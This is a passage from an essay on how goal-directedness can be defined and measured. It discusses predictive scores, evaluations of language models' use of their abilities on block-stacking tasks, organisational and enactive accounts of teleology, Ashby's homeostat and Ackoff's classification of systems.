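A marble released on the left or right side of a bowl always rolls toward the bottom. If an investigator models the marble's direction as a choice between two actions and gives moving toward the bottom the higher utility, the marble also scores 0.69. Dennett's approach can exclude the marble because he asked whether the intentional stance predicts anything that an observer could not predict more simply. The score compares the goal only with random guessing, so an investigator would also have to compare the goal with a physical description to rule the marble out.

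The lectern scores 0 if it has only one possible action in the model, because there is nothing to guess. If the model also includes moving away, the lectern scores 0.69 for the goal of staying put. The score therefore depends on the list of possible actions as well as the behaviour.

The score also depends on the choice of outcomes. A controller that always runs the furnace scores 0 for keeping the room comfortable and 0.69 for keeping the furnace running. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer directly to the system's actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would be uninformative. Conversely, a system may get a low score only because nobody thought of the outcome it was pursuing.

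Scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable either. Over ten independent choices, the controller's total score is 6.9 nats and the robot's is 3.7. Over twenty, the robot's total is 7.4, which is higher than the controller's total over ten. This makes sense if the score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, but not if it measures how strongly the system pursues one.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a windy four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured an optimal agent at each size. Its score for the stated goal was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when more ways of behaving would have succeeded. They then used an algorithm to search for the utility function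 that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The scores for these functions stayed between about 32 and 35 because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A goal that included only those squares predicted its route better than the goal it was given.

### Allowing for ability

A system can also fail because it lacks the ability to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

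GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the system's average performance, *R*₀ is the average for random actions, and *R*\* is what the system could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, its abilities would allow 16.5 cm and it actually builds 16 cm, it scores 1/1.5, or about 0.67. A clumsy model can therefore score 1 without doing the task perfectly.

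Everitt and colleagues gave models four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument |
| Cognitive effort | Name the way to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
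| Plan and execute | Build the two towers, although 20% of actions changed at random and irrelevant text sometimes appeared |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

They estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks. For the first task, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size on every block and stacked the two that seemed tallest. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting and averaged the results to get *R*\*.

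The eight models, all since replaced by newer ones, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each did every task 30 times with each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

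Models with similar task performance could differ in goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement on its own, but did no better than other models when building was the last step of a longer task, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the first task, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The length of the text the models had to process does not fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation.

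The method assumes that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, and that the models understand how the steps fit together. Logs of the runs support the second assumption, although the models needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. A harder problem is that the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be rationally pursuing both goals. Its low score would reflect a conflict between them, and Dennett's observer could predict its behaviour better by attributing both goals to it.

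The formula does not separate kinds of system either. If a heating controller always does as well as its parts allow, it scores 1.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem of ability and combine behavioural tests with an examination of internal states. In the behavioural tests, the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on grids of different sizes. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's moves depended on the task rather than on accidental features of the layout.

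Some grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. In another test, where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in about 67% of runs. An observer who attributes only the goal of reaching the square will predict most of the model's moves and treat the rest as noise. An observer who also attributes a slight attraction to keys would predict part of that noise, much as Brown might find a pattern in what Jones dismisses as error.

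### Black holes, kinds of cheese and a second mouse

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of their examples adapt one from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a mouse in a small grid can go left or right and finds cheese on one side.

In the first variation, there is no cheese, so all routes are equally good and a random walk looks the same as a search. In the next, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that random and optimal behaviour are again indistinguishable, and that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how someone formalises the case. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proof clearly applies here, because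 the mouse does make choices that lead to different intermediate states.

In this case, both actions lead to the same utility, so the noisy optimiser chooses each with probability ½ whatever the value of β. The score is ln ½ − ln ½ = 0, however the mouse behaves. The proof requires only that every policy earns the same utility, which is true here. Assigning a higher utility to reaching the black hole from the left can raise the score, but that changes the candidate goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that where 0 is the only possible score it is also the maximum, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means only that the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, which is the right result for the black hole.

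The missing cheese is a bigger problem for the measure. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid seems to have a goal, yet it scores 0 for obtaining cheese. An investigator could add cheese and measure the mouse again, but the first measurement would still have missed a goal the mouse already had. The feedback view has the same gap, but accounts based on inner representations do not.

The problem of granularity is more general. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could distinguish a goal with several conditions from the same goal with one more, for example, winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

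The measure can separate two such goals if an investigator finds a situation in which they imply different actions. Suppose the grid has cheddar on one side and mozzarella on the other, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar. The goal of eating cheddar scores 0.69, while the goal of eating any cheese scores 0 because both actions satisfy it equally well. If the mouse chooses at random, both goals score 0 in this test, and its earlier runs give no reason to prefer the narrower one.

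The goal of reducing hunger is harder to distinguish from the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. If the mouse can reduce its hunger only by getting cheese, its score for reducing hunger cannot exceed its score for getting cheese. To tell the two goals apart, the investigator would have to offer another kind of food. Even then, the mouse might have a different goal, such as getting food only on weekdays.

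Every account of goals faces this difficulty. The system-property view faces it with the living-room thermostat, and the representation view faces it when asked whether the cat's brain represents a mouse or any small furry animal. People's goals are not always precise either. Dennett imagines someone who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" The customer wanted beans but no particular number of them. It would be unreasonable to expect a measure to find a more exact goal than the system has.

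In the last example, two mice look for the same cheese. Each can smell it and observe the other's decision, but they decide simultaneously. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that each decision then depends on the other, so the diagram of causes contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. If the mice compete, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to guess whether its rival is cunning or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

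Part of the problem comes from describing the two mice as responding to each other's choices at the same instant, which they cannot do. If each responds to the other's previous move, the loop becomes a chain of events in time. An investigator who wants to measure only one mouse can also treat the other as part of its surroundings, provided that the other's way of responding stays fixed. A bluff would then look like a mistake if the investigator scored only the first step, but it could fit the goal well over the whole race. Measurement is still difficult when both animals keep adapting to each other, and this is a serious limitation for measuring AI agents that work in groups. However, it affects a measure designed for one decision-maker and not the idea of having a goal, because a mouse that remembers the smell of cheese still remembers it when a rival arrives.

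### Whether a relative measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard infer from these problems that a score measures only a relation between a system and the model used to describe it. They are right that it measures a relation, but a relation can be an objective fact. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and anyone with suitable instruments can measure either. Similarly, all investigators who use the same utility function, possible actions and situations will find that the controller scores ln 2. Dennett gave the same reply to the charge that goals attributed by an observer are not real.

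Goals can be treated mathematically without assuming that they are inherent in systems. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes the attribution of goals and beliefs as a perspective an observer may choose to take, and sets out to express that idea in mathematics. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the existing measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions explicit, but they reject the idea that a system has a single amount of goal-directedness independent of those assumptions. The controller that always runs the furnace supports their view, since it scores either 0 or 0.69 depending on the goal.

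Investigators can still find grounds for preferring one candidate goal to another by testing both in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score reflects only the conditions in which it was measured, and they suggest that deliberately changing those conditions might separate a true goal from one that merely coincided with it. In the earlier example of a thermostat in a room with a fireplace, the goal of keeping the thermostat's reading at 20 °C and the goal of keeping the whole house warm both score 0.69 on ordinary days. Suppose an investigator adds an equal number of choices made while the fire is burning and the study is cold. The controller leaves the furnace off each time, which is right for the reading but wrong for the house. The first goal still scores 0.69, but the controller's choices now suit the second only half the time, so its score falls to 0.

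## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

Some philosophers think that an organism has goals of its own because it must act to go on existing, whereas a machine has only the goals that people assign to it. A bacterium dies if it stops finding food. A heating controller can score perfectly for the goal of keeping its reading at 20 °C, yet it loses nothing when it fails. If the furnace breaks down, the people in the house get cold, but the controller goes on reading the temperature.

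### Serving a purpose and having one

In 1953, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued against cybernetics by distinguishing between serving a purpose and having one, according to *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024). A feedback mechanism on its own only serves a purpose, because something else has to build and repair it, and the mechanism need not help keep its builder or repairer going.

Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct Jonas's wider case for purposes in nature. Jonas held that natural science stopped explaining things by their purposes as a choice of method, which does not show that nature has no purposes. He also thought that evolution makes it implausible that only humans have them. Neither argument excludes machines, and Jonas instead used metabolism, the continual exchange of matter and energy through which an organism rebuilds itself, to identify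 the beings that act purposively.

Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, gave a more exact account of self-maintenance. It depends on constraints, which are structures that channel a process and stay unchanged while the process lasts. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, give the example of a cannon, whose barrel channels an explosion so that it drives the ball. Barrels wear out, and people make and repair them. In a living cell, the constraints make and repair one another. For example, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and some of the enzymes help to make the membrane. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence closure of constraints.

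On this account, an organism's basic goal is to maintain the conditions of its own existence. This goal sets a standard for the organism's activity without a designer or observer having to supply one, because an organism that does not behave in certain ways ceases to exist.

Not every causal cycle amounts to closure. River water evaporates, forms clouds and falls as rain that feeds the river again, but the slope of the ground would direct the water even if the river never altered its bed. A candle flame is harder to classify because it vaporises the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air, so it seems to help keep itself alight. Mossio and Bich left open whether such systems constrain themselves, but accepted that they would be minimally teleological if they did. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a similar objection to autopoiesis, an earlier theory of living things as systems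 that produce themselves. Chemical reactions that are sped up by their own products meet the theory's defining conditions but have no goal.

Bich now thinks that closure alone is too simple, because it treats having a goal as a matter of being alive or not and so cannot explain how an organism makes a mistake and then corrects it. He adds regulatory control, in which some parts sense the organism's condition or surroundings and adjust what other parts do. For example, a cell makes the energy-carrying molecule ATP from glucose only when its ATP supply is low. Regulation means that a system adjusts its activity in order to maintain itself, rather than its activity merely having that effect, and Bich describes this as actively pursuing a goal.

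This addition excludes the flame, which has at most one constraint and so no part that could regulate another. It may also exclude the valley of hares and lynxes that met Nagel's conditions, since some theorists argue that ecosystems achieve closure but not regulatory control. Bich allows, however, that nobody has shown they can't have both. The heating controller regulates the furnace in response to temperature, but the system lacks closure because the furnace does nothing to make or repair the controller.

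Nahas and Sachs discuss a worry that what counts as a constraint depends partly on what a researcher wants to explain, so one researcher might find closure in a candle flame and another might not. They consider this harmless when biologists use closure to model a particular process. It is a bigger problem for philosophers who use closure to decide which systems really have goals, because these philosophers want an answer that does not depend on anyone's interests.

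### Goals in a web of habits

Staying alive cannot be the goal of everything an organism does. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so swimming upstream does not help them survive. People also learn the piano and plan parties for reasons other than survival. The enactive approach in cognitive science, which explains the mind through an organism's activity in its surroundings, treats biological self-production as the foundation of purpose. In *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, McGann objected that the approach had no account of goals that also covered social and cultural activities.

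Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, address this gap by applying the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. Exercising a habit strengthens the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a large web of habits is different because the habits depend on one another and together form an identity that can last or fall apart. In their view, preserving this web is the agent's most general goal, so a person can have goals that do nothing for bodily survival.

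Barandiaran and Rama describe a particular goal as a second-order constraint, which shapes how an agent selects and combines habits but is not itself a habit. They also describe it as an attractor, a state toward which a system tends from a range of starting points. Being an attractor is not enough to make a state a goal, because the bottom of the bowl is an attractor for the marble, which has no goal of its own. If every attractor were a goal, death would be the main goal of every living thing, and an agent could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal.

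Their solution is to treat a goal as a temporary attractor. The agent's activity helps shape this attractor, and others replace it once the agent has satisfied it. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic blanket that bends under its weight. They acknowledge that the comparison can mislead, because the agent is the whole organisation that shapes the ball's path, not the passive ball. They do not attempt a precise mathematical description of such attractors, so nobody could yet use their account to calculate which goals a system has.

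Goals are nested. In the main example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass and needs to find both. The fridge and the pantry have no ginger ale, so the guest stops looking in the house but still wants the drink, and tries a shop and then a café. If every source had failed, the guest would have had to give up ginger ale and find another way to meet the higher goal it served, such as feeling at ease with the other guests.

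Barandiaran and Rama set out what behaviour must be like at each stage to count as teleological:

| Stage | Requirement | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The goal shapes the behaviour from the start | A walk on which someone happens to find a €50 note |
| Modulated execution | The agent can compensate for disturbances and change its strategy when something blocks it | A movement that runs its course whatever happens |
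| Meaningful termination | After success, the agent moves on. After failure, it adjusts, tries another way or turns to a related goal | A faulty washing machine that repeats one programme endlessly |

An agent does not have to display all of this in every action, but it must be disposed to do so. The execution requirement largely restates persistence and plasticity. The termination requirement adds more, because it concerns the effects of failure. Someone who keeps knocking on a door may be acting sensibly, since one knock is often not enough. A system is indifferent to failure if it stops and records "failed", and the failure has no further effect on what it does.

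The delivery robot can pass these tests. It sets out for an address, steers around pedestrians, takes the road if the footbridge is closed and starts on the next parcel after each delivery. If the house no longer exists, it can take the parcel back to the depot. Barandiaran and Rama would call such an artefact goal-directed in a loose sense, but they reserve "teleological" and "purposeful" for agents whose goals belong to a self-maintaining web. The robot is therefore distinguished from the party guest only by the requirement of self-maintenance, not by its behaviour at any stage.

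### The infant who searches the wrong box

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An adult hides a toy in box A while an infant of 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy in box B, again in full view. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it usually searches box A. More rounds with box A make the error more likely, and infants stop making it at about 12 months.

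There is evidence that the infant is pursuing a goal rather than just repeating a movement. When experimenters moved the box that infants were heading for, the infants changed course. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. The infant typically makes the error for five to seven trials, then searches in box B.

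There is less evidence on the other requirements. Barandiaran and Rama found no study that put an obstacle in the infant's way during this task, so they relied on research on infants encountering slopes and stairs. They also found little record of what infants do right after a wrong search, although experimental psychologists told them that some go straight from A to B. Researchers tend to exclude infants who give up, so little is known about abandonment.

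In their explanation, two attractors compete. The infant has a strong memory of moving toward A, built up by repeated searches, but only a brief memory of seeing the toy go into B. The infant may even look at B while moving toward A. Experiments that changed the infant's position support this explanation. Infants searched more accurately if they stood up for the B trials. When an experimenter moved them to the other side of the table after the A trials, they found the toy in B, because the leftward movement they had practised now took them there. Barandiaran and Rama therefore define the error as a failure of coordination between parts of the behaviour and between the behaviour and its end.

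They conclude that the infant's behaviour is teleological but not fully intentional. An intentional agent, in their sense, can also reshape its own goals by committing to one, ranking it above others or choosing a different way to pursue it. An adult who felt drawn to box A could decide to ignore the feeling, whereas the infant is trying to get the toy but cannot override the habit in this situation. Researchers have produced the same error in older children and in cats, dogs and horses, so one such error does not show that an agent lacks the power altogether.

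### Whether a goal has to be good for something

Bedau reached a related view by arguing that goal-directed behaviour must involve value. The marble in the bowl is not goal-directed, on his account, because its return to the bottom does no good to anything. An outcome is good for something, in his sense, only if it promotes or is part of that thing's own interests, which do not depend on how anyone else values the thing. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant wants nothing. A steady flow of water sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath but is not good for it, because the whirlpool has no interests.

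Lasting longer is not automatically a benefit, since a whirlpool gains nothing from it. Bedau admitted that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would require a theory of value, which he did not offer. Organisational theorists can point to closure and regulation, but they still have to explain why these features give a system interests.

Bedau's argument also does not restrict goals to self-maintaining systems. The behaviour can benefit a user, as when a governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed for the people who rely on it. Bedau imagines people using a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system that includes its users. The argument shows that machines have no goals of their own only if one adds that the benefit must go to the system itself.

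That addition is a problem even for animals. In Woodfield's example, a calf sucks the tip of the cow's tail and gets nothing from it, but sucking the tail is still its goal. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the behaviour sustains one of the calf's habits. But nearly any ingrained habit sustains itself, so "good for the system" would then mean little more than "likely to continue".

### The weapon that hunts the wrong ship

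Defenders of the system-property view deny that a machine gets its goal from its designers, which would make the goal whatever they intended. They argue that a machine without a designer could have a goal, and that a weapon could hunt people its designer never meant to kill. Tugby notes that the weapon example comes from Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply to Taylor.

Suppose a navy builds a torpedo to sink enemy warships by steering toward the loudest engine. In a busy harbour, the loudest engine belongs to a ferry. The torpedo turns whenever the ferry turns, gets back on course after a wave knocks it aside and ignores a quiet warship nearby. Someone trying to save the ferry could not predict any of this from the designers' intentions and would need to know what the torpedo responds to.

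Organisational theorists can accept all of this. The torpedo tracks loud engines, whatever the navy wanted, but sinking the ferry is a mistake only by the navy's standard. The torpedo's continued existence does not depend on hitting a target, and a hit destroys it.

The dispute therefore runs together whether a system has a goal, where the goal came from and whether anything is at stake for the system. The answers can vary independently:

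| System | What it works toward | Where the goal came from | What it loses by failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | A reading of 20 °C | Whoever set the dial | Nothing |
| Torpedo | The loudest engine | A mechanism that does not match its designers' intention | Nothing |
| Bacterium | Food | Evolution | Its life |
| Sheepdog | A gathered flock | Breeders and a trainer | A practised skill, and perhaps its home |

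The sheepdog example shows that a goal can come from outside and still be the animal's own. Mossio and Bich have no reason to disagree, since their account depends on a system's present organisation, not its history. For them, a goal is extrinsic when it is separate from the conditions of the system's existence. Calling such a goal "assigned from outside" is misleading because it sounds like a claim about where the goal came from.

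### A minimal directedness open to machines

*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) proposes that feedback and adaptive control give a system a minimal form of directedness, whether or not it is alive. The proposal sets six conditions:

1. The system's processes maintain its organisation through disturbances, and outside control does not wholly direct them.
2. Error signals guide what it does.
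3. It has identifiable variables whose stability counts as success.
4. It applies the same principle of control in varied situations, with suitably different responses.
5. Its settings can change through learning or adaptation.
6. It has enough possible responses to match the variety of disturbances it faces.

Directedness then comes in degrees. A thermostat only reacts, while Ashby's homeostat changes its own settings to recover stability. More advanced regulators use a model to anticipate disturbances, and the most advanced also plan. The paper inconsistently presents the thermostat as the simplest case of regulatory intentionality and excludes it for lacking the last three features on the list.

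Under the proposal, a language model that only produces text lacks the necessary feedback loop. Reinforcement learning agents, which adjust their behaviour to obtain more reward, come closer to meeting the conditions. A language model would also come closer if its outputs affected its surroundings and it received the results as input. According to *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems*, the conditions explain how a system behaves as if its states were about something, but meeting them does not imply that the states truly are.

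Most of these conditions concern whether a system has a goal. Only the first comes close to addressing whether anything is at stake for the system. Reinforcement learning does not clearly meet that condition, because developers usually choose the reward and an agent that earns less of it does not break down. Learning improves the agent's score but does not keep the agent in existence.

### A machine that had to maintain itself

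Mossio and Bich would accept that a non-living system had a goal of its own if it achieved closure. They knew of no clear example of closure outside biology, apart from theoretical and computational models, and expected that any real one would need chemistry so complex that it would be close to being alive.

Closure in a machine may be less remote than they suggest. A robot that only recharges its battery does not qualify, because charging neither makes nor repairs its parts. But a delivery robot could have two arms that repair each other and replace its wheels, while the wheels carry the arms to a store of spare parts. As Bich describes closure, each constraint must depend on another in the system for at least one condition of its existence, and maintenance counts as well as production. On a generous reading, the arms and wheels meet this standard, even though a factory made the spares.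 Organisms also depend on supplies they cannot make, such as vitamin C in the human diet. If the robot also checked its parts for wear and postponed deliveries to repair them, it would have regulatory control.

To satisfy Barandiaran and Rama, the robot would also need a network of learned routines that grew stronger with use and supported one another. Engineers could try to build that too. Even then, only some of the robot's goals would clearly be its own. Repairing a wheel would help maintain the robot, but delivering a parcel would not, unless the robot's electricity supply depended on delivering parcels on time.

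A follower of Jonas might reply that the robot still has less at stake than an organism. Bich stresses that living things cannot shut down their processes and persist, whereas the robot's owner could switch it off for the winter and restart it unharmed in spring. This distinguishes the robot from most animals, but some bacteria form spores that survive for years with almost no activity, and the bacteria still seek food once they start growing again.

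## Whether holding a state steady differs from pursuing a target

Animals have to keep quantities such as body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake within limits to survive. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called these essential variables, and Di Paolo (2006) defines adaptive behaviour as behaviour that helps to keep them within their limits. By that definition, hunting and shivering are adaptive for the same reason. A fox that chases a hare is pursuing something outside its body, but the chase also helps to hold the fox's blood sugar steady. Pursuing a target might therefore be just an indirect way of holding a state steady, and the heating controller and the light-seeking vehicle might differ less than they seem.

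### A machine that rewires itself

In 1947, according to Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate his theory of how organisms adapt. Time's *The Thinking Machine* likens it to "four storage batteries set in a square", with a small magnet swinging over each one. The magnets affect one another through electric currents. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, models the motion of each magnet with an equation that, in its simplest form, is

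ẍᵢ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*x*ₖ − ẋᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is how far magnet *i* has swung from its central position, ẋᵢ is its velocity and ẍᵢ is its acceleration. The number *a*ᵢₖ gives the strength and direction of the push that unit *k* exerts on unit *i*, and the last term is drag. If a unit acts only on itself and its *a* is −1, a swing to the right produces a push to the left, and the magnet settles at the centre. If its *a* is +1, the push is also to the right, and the magnet keeps moving away from the centre.

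When a magnet swings more than about 45° from the centre, a switch moves to a new position and gives the unit different connections, chosen at random. A summary of Ashby's book by Strix Research explains that the machine has four switches with 25 positions each, which allow 25⁴, or 390,625, arrangements. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine comes to rest only when its behaviour keeps the critical variable within its limits. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

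A thermostat has a single loop, which runs from the temperature to the furnace and back. If someone reverses its wires, the furnace will burn in a warm room and stay off in a cold one, and nothing in the thermostat will correct the fault. The homeostat has one loop that pushes its magnets back toward the centre and a second that rewires the first when it fails. If someone reverses a connection and this drives a magnet past its limit, the second loop starts a search for new connections.

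The search is blind because passing the limit shows that the current arrangement has failed, but not which one would work. If one arrangement in 20 is stable, the machine will try 20 on average before it settles. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) compares these random changes to mutations in evolution. The machine keeps no record of arrangements that worked, so it may have to search again when earlier conditions return.

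### Pursuit as the regulation of a distance

The case against a distinction is that pursuing a target can be redescribed as regulation. On this description, the light-seeking vehicle regulates the angle between its heading and the light toward zero. If the light is 40° to the left and the vehicle halves the angle every second, the angle falls to 20°, then 10°. If someone then moves the lamp so that the angle is 40° again, the halving starts over. A heated room follows the same pattern if it is 4 degrees too cold, then 2, then 1, then 4 again because someone has opened a window.

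| | Heating controller | Light-seeking vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Room temperature | Angle to the light |
| Value it tends toward | 20 °C | Zero |
| Disturbance | Someone opens a window | Someone moves the lamp |
| Correction | The furnace burns for longer | One motor turns faster |

The vehicle's distance from the lamp also falls toward zero as it drives forward, so an observer could instead treat that distance as the regulated variable.

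This argument has a mathematical version for rewards. In a theory by Keramati and Gutkin, an organism earns a reward whenever it reduces the gap between its needs and their set points. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, reports that Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking these rewards is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. They also showed that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the organism does best to take the shortest path back to its set point.

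Ashby speculated about a homeostat on wheels, with its limits set so that it would seek bright light. Battle simulated a robot of this kind, whose goal was to stay within range of a single lamp. An observer could accurately describe the robot either as keeping its illumination within limits or as pursuing the lamp.

Heylighen gives the most general version of this view in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022). Like Barandiaran and Rama, he interprets goals as attractors, but he adds that the attractor must be far from equilibrium. A room kept at 20 °C in winter is far from equilibrium because it needs a constant supply of energy, whereas a marble at the bottom of a bowl needs none. The states from which a system returns to an attractor form that attractor's basin. Heylighen argues that attractors and basins can explain plasticity, persistence and negative feedback, since the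 system compensates for any disturbance that leaves it in the same basin.

Suppose a vehicle always drives toward whichever of two lamps looks brighter. The lamps are 10 m apart, one is four times as bright as the other, and the light from each weakens with the square of the distance. On the line between them, the two look equally bright 3.3 m from the dimmer lamp. If someone pushes the vehicle from 2 m to 3 m away from the dimmer lamp, it will drive back toward that lamp, but if they push it to 4 m, it will go to the brighter one. The heating controller's basin also has an edge, at the point where the furnace can no longer keep up.

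However, a shared description is weak evidence that two things are of the same kind. Someone could also say that a falling stone regulates its height toward zero. Heylighen's requirement excludes the stone, but a whirlpool in a draining bath seems to meet it, because water keeps flowing through the whirlpool and it can form again after someone stirs the bath. The same mathematics can fit both regulation and pursuit, but the two could still differ in something the mathematics leaves out.

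### Ackoff's six types of system

Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, classified systems partly by whether they have any choice of behaviour. Ackoff, a management scientist, called a change in a system a reaction if some other event is sufficient to cause it. He called it a response if the other event is necessary but not sufficient. When someone flips a switch and a lamp comes on, the lamp reacts. When it gets dark and someone turns on the lamp, that person responds, because they could have gone on sitting in the dark. His classification has six types:

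| Type | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | React in only one way to each event, but differently to different events, so that the outcome stays the same | A heating system |
| Goal-seeking | Respond in different ways to the same event, in an unchanging environment, until it produces a particular outcome | An electronic rat that solves mazes |
| Multi-goal-seeking | Seek different goals in different situations, with the initial situation determining which | A computer that plays tic-tac-toe and checkers |
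| Purposive | Seek different goals that have a common property | The same computer, since each of its goals is to win a game |
| Purposeful | Change its goals under constant conditions, and so choose ends as well as means | A human being |
| Ideal-seeking | Choose ends, and after reaching each one seek another that is closer to an unattainable ideal | A scientist pursuing observations without error |

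Ackoff accepted that a heating system has the function of maintaining a temperature, but he reserved "goal-seeking" for systems that can try alternatives. He thought state-maintaining systems could adapt but not learn, because they cannot choose what they do.

Ackoff counted the compass as state-maintaining. If someone turns the case, the needle swings the opposite way relative to the case and ends up pointing north. Earlier in the same paper, he had called the compass a static system, meaning one to which nothing happens. This need not be a contradiction, because he allowed the same object to be described as static for one purpose and dynamic for another. A bigger difficulty is that the needle has no reading that could be wrong, so it does not work by negative feedback in the strict sense. The state-maintaining type therefore includes more than regulators.

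The electronic rat turns right when it runs into a wall. If another wall stops it, it goes in the opposite direction, and if that way is blocked too, it goes back the way it came. If it has a memory, it can take the successful path the next time. Ackoff wrote that a rat of this kind can eventually solve any solvable maze. This is too strong, because a rat that changes direction only when it hits a wall could start in a square corridor with an exit halfway along one side and circle past the exit forever. But Ackoff accepted that goal-seeking systems sometimes fail, so the rat can still be classified as goal-seeking.

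A critic could object that the rat has no more choice than the heating controller, because the wall and the rat's internal record that turning right has failed fully determine what it does next. Each combination of external event and internal state produces one reaction. Ackoff's criterion avoids this result only because it holds the environment constant and lets the system's internal state change. The criterion still provides a useful test, since an investigator can prevent a system from succeeding, keep its surroundings the same and see whether it tries something else.

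The light-seeking vehicle fails this test. If someone puts a pane of glass between the vehicle and the lamp, the light still reaches its sensors in the same pattern, so the vehicle keeps pushing against the glass. It has one fixed reaction to each pattern of light, so by Ackoff's criterion it belongs with the heating controller, although it pursues a target outside itself. The controller also fails, because it would keep the gas valve open if the furnace broke down. The homeostat passes, because it changes its connections until its magnets are steady.

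| | One reaction to each event | Tries alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a state steady | Heating controller | Homeostat |
| Pursues a target | Light-seeking vehicle | Electronic rat |

Ackoff's criterion separates the columns of this table, but the original question was about the rows. His examples also blur the distinction between goal-seeking and state-maintaining systems. He counted systems with automatic pilots as goal-seeking, but an autopilot that only holds a heading, with one rudder movement for each deviation, would be state-maintaining by his criterion.

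### Models that reach into the future

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, distinguish self-organising systems in general from agents whose models include the future results of their own actions. They use the free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as if they were reducing the mismatch between what they observe and what a model of the world predicts. They measure this mismatch by the variational free energy,

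*F* = −ln *P*(*o*) + *D*

where *P*(*o*) is the probability that the model gives to the observation *o*. The first term is called surprisal. It is about 0.1 for an observation with a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 for one with a probability of 0.1. *D* measures the error in the system's estimate of what caused the observation. Because *D* is never negative, *F* is always at least as large as the surprisal. An animal that feels unexpectedly hot can reduce the mismatch by revising its estimate of how hot the day is, or by moving into the shade.

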